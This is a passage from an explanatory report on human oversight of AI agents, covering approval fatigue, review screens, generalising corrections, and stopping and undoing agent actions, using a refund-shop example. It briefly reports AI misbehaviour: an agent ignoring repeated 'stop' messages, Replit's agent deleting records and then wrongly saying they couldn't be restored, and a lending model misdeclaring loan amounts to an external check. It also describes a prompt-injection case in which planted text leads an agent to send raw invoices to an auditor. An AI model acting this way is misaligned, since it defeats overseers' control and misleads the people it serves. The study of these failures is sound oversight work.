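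The effect can be large. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, but the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, which made the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

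Part of that gap comes from correct suggestions helping people, so the gap overstates the harm done by wrong ones. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) separates the two effects by comparing medical experts' decisions with their own earlier estimates. The experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample. In 560 assessments with AI advice, they switched their answer to match the advice 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and abandoned a correct judgement in 38, or about 7% of all the assessments. Because that rate includes assessments where the advice was right, the rate for wrong advice alone must be higher. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate.

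Someone who has approved a hundred harmless actions tends to stop reading the approval prompts, which software developers call approval fatigue. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in an earlier post by the company. When the agent shows them a plan instead, they reject it 39% of the time.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If 97% of the actions are fine, a perfect reviewer will approve 97% of them. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is better evidence because the testers should have refused every dangerous command mixed in with the ordinary prompts. They refused about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

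Past approvals are therefore a poor guide to what a person wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving, rather than from growing trust. If the manager approves 200 refunds in a row without reading them, software that learns from past decisions which actions to allow would count 200 endorsements. A person who approves fewer individual steps isn't necessarily paying less attention, either. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users let the agent run for longer but also interrupt it more often.

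Some prompts don't give even an attentive reader enough information to judge what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, usually because it showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, for example, but approving it allows whatever code is in the script to run.

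Trębacz and colleagues similarly attribute uninformed approvals to fatigue, lack of expertise or both. The two causes need different remedies. Sending the manager fewer prompts would help if she is tired, but not if she can't tell from the prompt what she is agreeing to.

### Showing the consequence of an action

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied what to put in the prompt. In their main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. Text planted in one of the documents misleads the agent into copying the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and asking to send that file to the auditor.

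The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is ordinary. The action is wrong only because of what the agent put in the file several steps earlier. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative authorization failure, in which an action that is acceptable on its own completes something the user has forbidden. The twenty £45 refunds to one customer were a simple case that a running total would have stopped, but here someone has to trace where the file's contents came from.

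Their approval screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, follows four design principles:

- Show the user's original restriction word for word. The user then compares the action with "summary totals only" and not with a vague memory of it.
- Show the exact action, including the tool, the file and the recipient. These details come from a separate record of what the agent did, not from the agent's description, and the system checks again if they change after the user has reviewed them.
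- State the combined effect of this action and the earlier steps. The example screen says, "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", and adds that sending it would pass it to the auditor.
- Let the user check every claim. Each statement links to the recorded events that support it, and missing evidence appears as missing.

The screen describes the effect without calling it a violation, so the user still has to judge it.

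To write such a statement, the system has to determine what each file contains, so it records each file's ancestry. When the agent writes a new file, the file inherits the ancestry of everything the agent read to make it. If L(z) is the ancestry of a file z, and the agent made z′ from z₁ to z_k, then L(z′) includes all of L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(z_k). Renaming or reformatting a file therefore doesn't remove the raw invoices from its ancestry. But a file that contains only the correct total also descends from those invoices, so the system also has to consider how the agent derived each file.

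Hossain and colleagues tested the screen with 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each person used one of four interfaces and made 12 decisions, six about safe requests and six about unsafe ones. The first interface, a plain prompt, gave a short description of the action. The second added the exact details of the action, and the third added the user's original instruction and a complete chronological log. The fourth, the ledger, contained the same facts as the log but organised them by consequence.

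| | Plain prompt | Exact action | Full log | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Legitimate requests approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Comprehension questions answered correctly | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
| Reported workload (higher is harder) | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |

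Most of the fall in unsafe approvals came from giving people more information. The comparison between the log and the ledger is more interesting because only the arrangement of the information changed, but the evidence for an effect is weaker. People approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the ledger. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated a reduction of 7.9 percentage points. Under their model, there is a 95% probability that the true difference lies between a reduction of 19.7 points and an increase of 3.8 (the 95% credible interval). With only 20 people per interface, the ledger may have made no difference to approvals. The evidence that it saved about five seconds per decision is somewhat stronger, since that interval just excludes zero.

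The ledger didn't help when a violation depended on a chain of several steps, which is where reviewers would most want help. People approved 7 of 30 of these unsafe requests with either interface. One sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through three or four files, and Hossain and colleagues suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation for these cases.

People also approved fewer legitimate requests as the screens became more detailed. This drawback looks small in the study because half of the requests were unsafe, but a manager would see far fewer unsafe ones. If 40 of her 2,000 prompts were unsafe and she performed exactly like the people in the study, she would approve 22 of the 40 and refuse 163 legitimate requests with the plain prompt. With the ledger, she would approve about 10 and refuse 278. She would stop 12 more unsafe actions but wrongly refuse 115 more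 requests, and the work would take about 18 hours instead of 9. Her actual results would probably differ from the study's, because people pay less attention when problems are rare.

Everyone in the study saw correct statements about the consequences. A working system has to find those consequences itself, so Hossain and colleagues tested that part separately. Out of 120 points at which an agent was about to break a restriction, the system detected 107, missed seven and reported too little evidence to decide on six. When it blocked actions automatically, one agent did something unauthorised in 6 of 120 test runs, down from 52, and still completed 100 legitimate tasks, down from 104. Without its record of ancestry, the system detected 48 of 80 cumulative violations, down from 69. With an incomplete record of events, it detected 51 of 80, and blocking every uncertain action cut the share of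 legitimate tasks completed to 76.7%.

Nobody has yet tested how often people notice when the ledger is wrong. A confidently worded but false summary could cause the same automation bias that the design is meant to reduce, so Hossain and colleagues insist on links to the evidence. They also suggest marking the missing evidence in uncertain cases and sending those cases to a person, instead of blocking them all.

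### Why a reasonable process misleads

An approval prompt comes before an action, but a reviewer often has to judge finished work. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of this task with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. The participants used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and shows a trace of its steps, including the plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots.

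In the first study, people ran several tasks at once and checked the results. One task was to calculate how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Of 12 completed attempts, 10 ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three people noticed the estimate, but none of them got the right answer. Only two people noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price.

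The second study compared three summaries of the trace: a flowchart of the steps, a short text with links to evidence, and a list of requirements and assumptions. People recognised the agent's wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the list. Each summary came with different tasks, so easier questions may explain some of the difference. But people who accepted wrong answers often gave the same reason, which one of them put as "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable."

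A reasonable process is weak evidence that an answer is right, because wrong answers usually have one too. "Visit the aquarium's website, find the prices and compare the totals" is a sensible plan whether the agent finds the child's price or makes it up. Suppose an agent gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and its process looks reasonable for 76 of the right answers and 18 of the wrong ones. A reviewer who accepts every answer with a reasonable process will accept 94, of which 18 (19%) are wrong, which is hardly better than the 20% error rate she started with. To do better, she has to look for something that differs between right and wrong answers, such as whether the child's price appears on the page the agent cites.

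The process still matters to reviewers. Some people felt lost when they saw only requirements, and they went back to the full trace more often. The requirements list also took the longest to use, averaging nearly nine minutes per task against six and a half for each of the others.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore linked the list to the trace. A requirement was something that had to be true for the answer to be right, and a symbol showed whether the agent had met it, contradicted it or not found out. An assumption was a choice the agent had made without asking. Clicking on either took the reader to the relevant text and screenshots. Each participant judged four answers with this interface and four with a version of the ordinary one. Two answers in each set were wrong.

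The paper reports the results as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results, with a slight correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. For example, people who correctly recognised a wrong answer took 271 seconds on average with the ordinary interface and 230 with the new one. Dividing the 41-second difference by the spread of about 62 seconds gives −0.65 after the correction. The minus sign means the new interface was faster.

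| What changed with the new interface | Ordinary | New | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 |
| Share of all answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

With the new interface, people judged two more answers correctly out of 48. The paper's averages imply that they recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the gain came from accepting two more right answers, not from catching more errors. The new interface also made people more confident about the errors they missed.

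These numbers are small, and the confidence interval for the time saved includes zero, while the interval for the rise in confidence barely excludes it. Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces. Even so, the result is a good reason not to judge a review screen by how fast or confident it makes people.

Some of the confidence may come from how the symbols were assigned. The researchers prepared the lists by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green tick even if the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. They suspect that a column of ticks reassured people. Because the ledger records events separately, it would remove false ticks about what the agent did, such as which file it opened, but not about what the agent understood. It could show that the agent read the returns policy,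 but not that the agent interpreted it correctly.

Participants also changed their minds about what counted as a good answer, which is the criteria drift described earlier. One noticed that the agent had found only five of six recipes and decided that five were enough. A study that scores answers only as right or wrong would treat this accepted error as a missed one, and so exaggerate how much reviewers overlook.

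### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

Longer explanations of the agent's reasoning do not reliably reduce overreliance. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task. For a refund, a link to the courier's delivery record would make the agent's answer easy enough to check, but three paragraphs on why the claim seems doubtful would not.

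Another approach is to make the reviewer think before she can agree with the machine. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos adapted cognitive forcing, a method from medicine that interrupts quick judgements. For instance, the software can hide the machine's recommendation until the reviewer has entered her own decision. These designs reduced overreliance on the machine more than explanations did, but people liked them less, and they mainly helped those who enjoy demanding thought.

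*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes the same trade-off: the measures that reduced overreliance most were often the ones people found frustrating, complex or cumbersome. Such measures don't always work, either. *AI Watchdog* reports that three of them failed to reduce bias in a study of 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

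Telling people which recommendations to doubt may be less annoying. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. Those who received sound advice scored 84.9%, while those who received advice with planted errors in three cases scored 73.3%, even though all the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* later tested 72 doctors with a newer model, again with errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's usual accuracy and a red, amber or green light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher than the group without these cues (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

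The lights gave the doctors new information about which advice was bad, so the trial doesn't show that they thought harder. Such lights would also miss any mistake that all the models share, such as refusing the claims from the lost vanload.

If the manager decided every request before seeing the agent's answer, she would spend the full 100 hours on her 2,000 requests, instead of about 18 with a well-organised screen. She could instead have the software hide the agent's answer in one request out of ten, chosen at random. She would then spend 10 hours on those 200 requests and about 17 on the other 1,800.

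The hidden cases would also show how much the agent's answer influences her. Suppose she disagrees with the agent on 20 of the 200 requests where she decides first (10%), but overrides it on only 54 of the other 1,800 (3%). Since the software chose the cases at random, the gap is probably due to her seeing the agent's answer. She may have found its evidence convincing, or just found it easier to agree. The shop would have to recheck some of the cases to find out which.

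### A review screen for one refund

Suppose a customer has returned a £68 coat and the agent proposes to refuse the refund as late. The manager's screen could look like this:

- **Your instruction:** "The 30 days run from delivery, because customers need time to try things on."
- **Proposed action:** Refuse £68 on this order. The refusal email goes out in 24 hours unless you change the decision.
- **What this would do:** The coat came back 34 days after purchase and 27 days after delivery. The customer would get no refund.
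- **Evidence:** Order record, courier's delivery scan and warehouse receipt, each one click away.
- **Assumption:** The agent counted from the purchase date.
- **Not found:** Whether the coat had its tags on.
- **Your decision:** Pay, refuse, or pass to someone else.

The software should take the dates from the shop's own records, not from the agent's summary, and show the original entry beside any value the agent has worked out from it. Lonkar recommends this for financial documents, so that a reviewer can tell whether the machine misread a figure or misinterpreted it. On this screen, the manager can see that the agent has the right delivery date but has not used it.

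The three buttons should take equal effort to use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes if a correction took extra work. If "refuse" takes one click but "pay" opens a form, the shop is encouraging her to agree with the agent. The software should ask her for a short reason whichever button she presses, at least in a sample of cases.

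The screen has no long account of how the agent reached its decision, because a plausible account would look much the same if the decision were wrong. The reviewer can open the full trace if the dates and evidence aren't enough to judge the decision.

### Four outcomes to count

The number of requests the manager has approved is a poor measure of whether her review is useful. Lonkar proposes counting four outcomes instead: the reviewer corrects a machine error, accepts a machine error, wrongly changes a correct output, or escalates a case she can't resolve. To turn these counts into rates, the shop also needs the number of correct outputs she left alone.

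Suppose the agent refers 500 decisions to her, of which 80 are wrong. The table compares a useful reviewer with one who presses the buttons at random but equally often:

| Outcome | Useful reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Error caught and corrected | 52 | 12 |
| Error accepted | 22 | 66 |
| Correct decision wrongly changed | 21 | 61 |
| Doubtful case escalated | 15 | 15 |
| Correct decision accepted | 390 | 346 |

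Both reviewers approve 412 decisions, override 73 and escalate 15, so a report on their activity would make them look identical. But the useful reviewer reduces wrong decisions from 80 to 43, not counting the escalated cases, while the random reviewer increases them to 127.

A reviewer's wrong changes to a machine's decisions deserve as much attention as the errors the reviewer accepts, because people can also trust a machine too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the United States Military Academy with members of the public. The public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of cases and cadets in 3.9%, but both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. A shop that counted only accepted errors might give a high rating to a reviewer who overrode the agent at every opportunity.

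Escalations need a separate count because a manager may escalate out of good judgement or to avoid deciding. If the next person settles most of the escalated cases in a few seconds from facts already on the screen, the manager is probably escalating too much. If she never escalates, she may be guessing when the evidence is missing.

Accepted errors are the hardest to count because they look like correct decisions in the shop's records. A second person could decide a random sample of the approved requests again without seeing either earlier answer. But with 22 errors among 412 approvals, a sample of 50 would contain only two or three. The shop could also plant known mistakes in the queue, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands, and hold back the resulting decisions so that no customer is affected. If the manager caught 13 of 20 planted errors, her estimated detection rate would be 65%,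 with a 95% confidence interval from 43% to 82%. To test whether she reads the screen, the planted errors would have to resemble the agent's real ones. A refusal that counts 34 days from the wrong date would work, but she could catch a £9,000 refund for a scarf at a glance.

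## How one correction changes other decisions

A customer asks for a refund on a lamp 41 days after delivery because it arrived with a cracked base. The agent refuses the request as late, but the manager overrides the refusal and issues the refund. Her decision settles this case, but the agent also needs to determine how it affects other late requests.

Her correction could mean at least three things. She may have made an exception for this customer, who has shopped with her for years. She may think the 30-day deadline shouldn't apply to parcels damaged in transit. Or she may have decided that 30 days is too short for everybody. The record shows only that she changed "refuse" to "pay", which fits all three.

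### Why one example cannot settle the rule

The same difficulty arises in programming by example, in which a person shows a computer the results they want for a few inputs and the computer looks for a program that produces them. Flash Fill in Microsoft Excel is a familiar version. If someone types "12" beside "12 March 2026", they may want the first two characters, the first number or the day of the month. For a row containing "2026-03-12", those three rules would give "20", "2026" and "12", so the result the person wants there would show which rule they meant.

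Suppose the refund agent records ten facts about each request, such as the product, the price and whether the parcel was damaged. One kind of rule pays every request that matches the lamp request on a chosen set of those facts. There are 1,024 (2¹⁰) such rules, ranging from one that requires all ten facts to match and covers little besides the lamp to one that requires none and pays everybody. If the manager also pays a request that shares only four of the facts, including the damage, 16 (2⁴) rules still fit her decisions. If she then refuses one that matches the lamp request in everything except the damage, eight remain, and all of them require the damage to match.

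A program can deal with the remaining ambiguity by choosing the simplest rule that fits. But after a single override, the simplest rule is to pay everyone, so this method works only if earlier refusals exclude that rule. The program can instead show the person several candidate rules, or ask about a case where those rules give different results.

If the longer deadline would be 45 days, two questions can distinguish the manager's three possible meanings. The first is whether to refund another customer's kettle, which arrived damaged and was reported after 52 days. Only the damage rule would cover it. The second is whether to refund an undamaged coat returned after 38 days, which only the longer deadline would cover. If she refuses both, the lamp was probably an exception. If she approves both, she wants something that none of the three meanings covers, and the software should let her say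 so.

### When software turns a decision into a rule

In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) built a system for comparing ways to involve users in an agent's permissions. In one of their examples, the agent receives an email asking it to forward the details of a family reunion, and perhaps only the user knows whether the sender is a relative. They tested six permission assistants, programs that help settle such requests, in three scenarios with three kinds of simulated user. Input from the user could make privacy and security much stronger, and help from AI could reduce the user's mental effort, but no design was best in every context.

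One of the assistants turns a single decision into a broader rule. Yan reports that, in the simulations, a rule that suits one case may not fit a later one. For instance, a user who lets the agent send the reunion details to a cousin has not agreed to share them with everyone who claims to be a cousin. Tests with simulated users can reveal this problem, but not how often real people would accept such a rule.

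Some software already offers to turn a single decision into a rule. The *Permission system* documentation for AgentScope, a toolkit for building agents, describes approval prompts that include an automatically generated rule. If the user accepts the rule, the software keeps it for future actions. Two of the 21 research proposals that Michael and Roesner reviewed similarly apply a user's answers to later requests.

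*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes ConLeash, a tool that lets the user choose how far an approval extends. When an agent tries to search a file, ConLeash offers to allow that file, its folder or a larger part of the project. It then allows later actions inside that boundary and prompts the user again when one falls outside. Saving approval for only the exact action would be safe but nearly useless, because a file with a different name would trigger another prompt.

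In 50 real work sessions from six developers, ConLeash flagged 278 of the 291 actions that crossed a boundary, while ordinary "always allow" permissions flagged none. The difference is partly due to the test's design, since Li and colleagues defined the boundaries and "always allow" wasn't designed to detect them. In a separate study, 16 participants granted lasting permissions with a limited scope 3.5 times as often with ConLeash as they granted unlimited ones with the ordinary prompt, and 15 preferred ConLeash. People seem willing to choose a scope when they see the options, but these figures don't measure whether they chose the right one.

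A more cautious approach extends a decision only to cases that logically follow from it. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (Flemings, Yi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who has let an agent give a bank their full Social Security number to open an account. If the same bank asks for part of the number for the same purpose, the earlier approval covers it, because part of the number reveals less than the whole. If the user had approved sharing only part of the number, the agent would have to ask before sharing all of it.

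Flemings and colleagues compared this method with giving a language model the user's earlier decisions as examples. On requests that users considered appropriate, their method's F1 error (the distance from a perfect score of 1) was up to 40.6% lower. A reduction of that size would raise an F1 of 0.80 to about 0.88. The method relies on a language model to rank kinds of data by sensitivity, and a mistake in the ranking would produce a wrong decision that looks logical.

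This method would also pay for an identical damaged lamp reported after 35 days, but not one reported after 50. It seldom extends a correction too far, but the manager would have to decide many more cases of damaged parcels herself.

### Previewing and testing a correction

A shop could handle each correction in six steps:

1. The manager records why she overrode the agent, in this case because the lamp was damaged in transit.
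2. The software proposes several scopes, from this request alone to every late request.
3. It applies each scope to the batch and lists the decisions that would change, with those still on hold separate from those already sent.
4. It tests each scope on cases that people decided earlier and shows her the disagreements.
5. She chooses or edits a scope, and the software applies it.
6. The software keeps the old rule, the date and her reason, and marks every decision with the version that produced it.

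Suppose the agent now counts the 30 days correctly and has refused 200 requests as late. It has sent 140 of those refusals, and the other 60 are still in their 24-hour hold. The shop also has 50 late requests that staff settled by hand last spring. The preview might look like this:

| Scope | Held refusals that would change | Sent refusals that would change | Disagreements with 50 staff decisions |
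|---|---|---|---|
| This customer only | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Damaged in transit, up to 60 days | 12 | 28 | 2 |
| 45 days for everyone | 27 | 63 | 20 |

The longer deadline would overturn far more decisions than the manager probably had in mind when she paid for one lamp. The damage rule matches the staff's decisions on 48 of the 50 old requests, but this is weaker evidence for the rule than it seems. Suppose only six of those requests involved damage. The rule leaves the other 44 as refusals, so matching the staff on those isn't evidence that it treats damaged parcels correctly. It matches the staff on four of the six damage requests, and the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 30% to 90%.

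The two disagreements are worth reviewing because the staff may have made mistakes, or they may have noticed that the customer could have broken the item at home. If they noticed that, the manager might ask for a photograph of the damaged packaging.

ConLeash's design includes a similar test. In principle, it looks for the simplest set of rules that gives the same answers as the current set on every case so far, as well as the user's new decision:

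π* = arg min O(π′), subject to Decide(π′, ψ) = Decide(π, ψ) for every ψ in S

Here π is the current set of rules, π′ is a possible replacement, O measures complexity and S is the set of earlier cases. ConLeash approximates this by offering the user a few candidate replacements. The condition would be too strict for the refunds, because the 28 refusals already sent are also earlier decisions, and the manager wants to change them. The shop should therefore test a new rule against decisions that people made, not against the agent's own record.

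*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes a similar test in a factory. A system warns that a pump needs replacing because its pressure fluctuates. The operator thinks the warning is premature and considers raising the threshold. Before she does, she can look up old cases in which the pump failed and check whether the system would still have given a warning at the higher threshold.

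Herrmann describes intervention interfaces, controls that let a person change what an automated process does without switching it off for good. For a system that decides cases, his levels of intervention start with rejecting a decision, then move to changing it or altering a rule for one case, and then to trying out a new rule, applying it to future cases of a certain type and changing several linked cases at once. The higher levels take more thought. The cracked lamp case only requires changing the decision, but the damage rule requires a change that applies to future cases.

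Herrmann defines interventions as temporary. The system returns to normal after a set time or event, so nobody has to remember to switch it back. The manager could let the damage rule run until Friday and then decide whether to keep it. Herrmann adds that if people have to intervene routinely, they should reconfigure or replace the system. When the manager has overridden three refusals for the same reason, the software might reasonably suggest a permanent rule.

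*What a Memory Preview Cannot Tell You* (2026) makes a similar distinction for assistants that remember what people choose. A one-off choice can never count as a lasting preference, and an explicitly stated preference can count as one only for the original task. If the shop's system worked this way, an override without a reason would change one refund, and the manager would have to state a rule before the system changed any other refunds.

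The same paper says that a preview lets people check whether they have understood what a setting does. A manager who sees "28 sent refusals would change" can learn that the damage rule applies further back than she expected, but she still has to decide whether it should. Seeing a few of the 28 requests would help her decide more than the number alone would.

### When corrections conflict

Suppose the manager adds the damage rule on Monday, and on Tuesday tells the agent to refuse all clearance goods. On Wednesday, a customer reports that a clearance lamp arrived damaged. The first correction requires the agent to pay, but the second requires it to refuse.

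ConLeash looks for the narrowest rules that cover a case. If one rule lies entirely inside another, the narrower one applies. If neither lies inside the other and they conflict, as with the clearance lamp, ConLeash asks the user. Yan's prototype applies the most restrictive rule. That makes sense for permissions, where blocking an action is usually the safer mistake, but in the shop it would refuse an honest customer whenever two rules conflicted. Applying the latest correction would also refuse the clearance lamp, only because the manager's correction about clearance goods came last.

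Corrections should not override fixed constraints. For example, no correction about damage should allow a refund to a different card. ConLeash has rules that no approval can override, but in single-service tests it blocked only 86% of the action sequences that broke one. Some rules depended on distinctions it couldn't express, such as whether an email address belongs to an outsider.

Removing a correction can be as confusing as adding one. In *AC4A* (2026), a system for controlling an agent's access, a user may hold two overlapping permissions, so deleting one doesn't necessarily remove the access. Similarly, if the manager withdraws the damage rule but has also told the agent to be generous to regular customers, some damaged parcels will still get late refunds. Before she deletes a rule, she needs to see which decisions will change, because the list of remaining rules won't make this obvious.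 People need to withdraw rules fairly often. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of someone the user no longer trusts.

A correction can also help one group of customers and harm another. Suppose the shop requires a photograph with each of 400 damage claims:

| Customers | Wrong payments prevented | New wrong refusals | Change in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
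| 300 who ordered online | 50 | 0 | −50 |
| 100 who ordered by phone | 5 | 30 | +25 |
| All 400 | 55 | 30 | −25 |

The rule reduces the total number of errors by 25, but it leaves customers who ordered by phone worse off, many of whom can't easily upload a photograph. If the preview showed only the total, the manager would see an improvement and miss the harm to these customers. The manager could let phone customers describe the damage instead, although that might make it easier to cheat by phone.

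### Stopping the agent

The damage rule changes the 12 held refusals before anyone receives them. Another 28 customers have already read that they won't get their money. As *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) points out, correcting an agent's information does not restore what its earlier actions changed. The manager may need up to four different operations:

- **Pause.** The agent starts nothing new but keeps its place, so it can continue once she has checked something.
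- **Stop.** The run ends and the agent loses its permission to act.
- **Undo.** The shop reverses an action and restores the earlier state, for example by removing a refusal from the outbox before it goes out.
- **Compensate.** The shop takes a new action to make up for one it can't reverse, such as paying a customer it wrongly refused and apologising.

Pausing the agent is enough if she wants to test the damage rule, but stopping it makes more sense if it is paying strangers. Neither undoes what the agent has already done, and stopping it mid-step can leave a refund paid but still marked open in the shop's records, so the next run might pay it again.

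If the manager types "stop" into the chat, the agent's language model receives it as more text, and three such messages failed to stop Summer Yue's email agent. A stop button should therefore act on something the agent doesn't control. It could end the agent's process, withdraw its access to the payment system and freeze any letters in the outbox, since the mail server can keep sending them after the agent has stopped.

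A check outside the model can block loans that the model should not have approved, as an experiment in *Janus* (2026) shows. This is a different system from the Janus by Brigham and colleagues. The model stayed within its lending limit when its instructions included the limit. When they didn't, it approved six loans above the limit in one version of the test. An ordinary agent paid these loans, but a program outside the model blocked all six.

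But that program read the amount the model declared, so in another test it paid several loans whose declared amount was lower than the real request. An external check depends on receiving accurate information. A stop button has the advantage that it can block every payment without identifying the wrong ones.

### What software can undo

*Revisable by Design* (2026) divides an agent's situation into what the agent has in its context and what it has changed in the world. Software can always restore an earlier context by deleting the later text, but it can undo a change in the world only if another action reverses it. Reading an order changes nothing, so it needs no reversal. For some other actions, no remedy exists or the remedy is too burdensome.

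Restoring only the agent's context or only its environment causes trouble. If the shop restores its order records but the agent's context still contains the line "refund completed", the agent may skip a customer who hasn't received any money. If the software restores both but keeps no record of the failed attempt, the agent may repeat its mistake. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the context and environment together and saves a separate note about the failed attempt, which the agent can use when it tries again.

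To undo a series of actions, many designs borrow the saga, a method Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed for databases in 1987. Each step in a long process has a compensating step, and if the process fails, the software runs the compensating steps in reverse order. According to *POLAR* (2026), the SagaLLM system prepares the compensating steps when it plans the work. Another system, STRATUS, keeps a stack of completed actions for a separate undo agent to reverse.

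The order in which actions are undone matters because later actions can depend on earlier ones. Suppose the agent gives a customer £40 of store credit and then uses it to order a replacement lamp. The shop has to cancel the lamp order before it takes back the credit, or the order will be unpaid. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) works out these dependencies from a log of completed actions. After a failure, it first retries the action if the fault may be temporary, then looks for another way to do it, and compensates for completed actions only if that fails. A compensating action can fail too, and somebody then has to finish the repair by hand.

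Corrections are harder to carry out when several agents are involved. If a second agent has already sent the lamp to the courier, the first can't simply cancel the order. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) treats compensation (reversing or offsetting completed actions) among concurrent agents as an open problem.

There is little research on undo compared with the number of agents that can act. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of how agents store and manage information, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, or about 6%. That count includes systems that only correct a stored fact or reverse part of a task. Fewer could reverse an outside effect such as a payment. According to the survey, rollback also depends on what the software records when the agent acts. A shop that didn't record which rule produced each refusal can't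 find the 28 damaged parcels later. Such records also matter to users, since the practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* cared whether they could undo an action and work out afterwards what had happened.

Asking the agent is also a poor way to find out whether an action can be undone. The investor whose records Replit's agent deleted got them back, although the agent had told him he couldn't, which could have led him to give up on data that the company still had. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026), a Replit spokesman says that saved checkpoints reversed the deletion, and that Replit has since made the agent search the company's documentation before answering such questions.

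### Actions that nobody can take back

*Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes that software declare in advance how to reverse each action, who has the authority to do so, what it costs and how long the chance lasts. For the refund agent, part of that declaration might look like this:

| Action | How to reverse it | Who can do so | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a refusal on hold | Remove it from the outbox | The shop | 24 hours |
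| Edit an order record | Restore a saved copy | The shop | As long as it keeps the copy |
| Refund a card | Ask for the money back | The customer | None, but the customer may refuse |
| Send a refusal | Not possible; pay and apologise | – | – |

Authority should have its own column because an agent that can take an action can't always reverse it. The gym agent could cancel a stranger's place on the waiting list but couldn't restore it.

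Disclosing information is the clearest example of an action nobody can undo. If the agent emails one customer's address to another, the shop can ask the recipient to delete it, but the recipient has still seen it. An executive at Rubrik, which sells software for rolling back agents' changes, told IT Brew that bank transfers and actions outside a company's own systems are also harder to undo. The *Five-Plane Reference Architecture* would require explicit authorisation for actions the software can't compensate for.

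A delay can make an irreversible action reversible for a while. IT Brew describes a cleaning company whose agent updated job records and could overwrite a good record with a bad one, which might affect what people were paid. A consultant added a second agent that first collects new records in a temporary store. The 24-hour hold on refusals also gives the shop time to reverse them, but only if someone looks at them before it ends.

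A small first batch limits the harm from a mistake that nobody notices in time. If a misreading affects a share s of the requests and the first batch contains n, the agent makes about s × n wrong decisions before the manager checks. The misread 30-day clause affected 3% of the requests, so a first batch of 500 would have produced about 15 wrong refusals instead of 300, and compensating those 15 customers might have taken a morning.

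The first batch has to be random. If the agent starts with the 500 oldest requests, the batch may include none from the week of the lost vanload. Even a random 500 would contain only about three of the vanload claims, so the manager could follow it with 2,000 requests and then the remaining 7,500, checking for new patterns each time before she lets the agent continue.

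## Time, authority and responsibility

Small first batches, previews and stop buttons help only if somebody examines the agent's decisions and can act on what they find. Suppose the manager gives that job to a clerk who has a good review screen but has only one day for all 10,000 requests, has never worked in returns, and can't change the agent's instructions. The screen shows that the agent counted 30 days from purchase, but the clerk may not know that the staff count from delivery. Even if he does, he can correct the refusals only one at a time.

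### Four conditions of oversight

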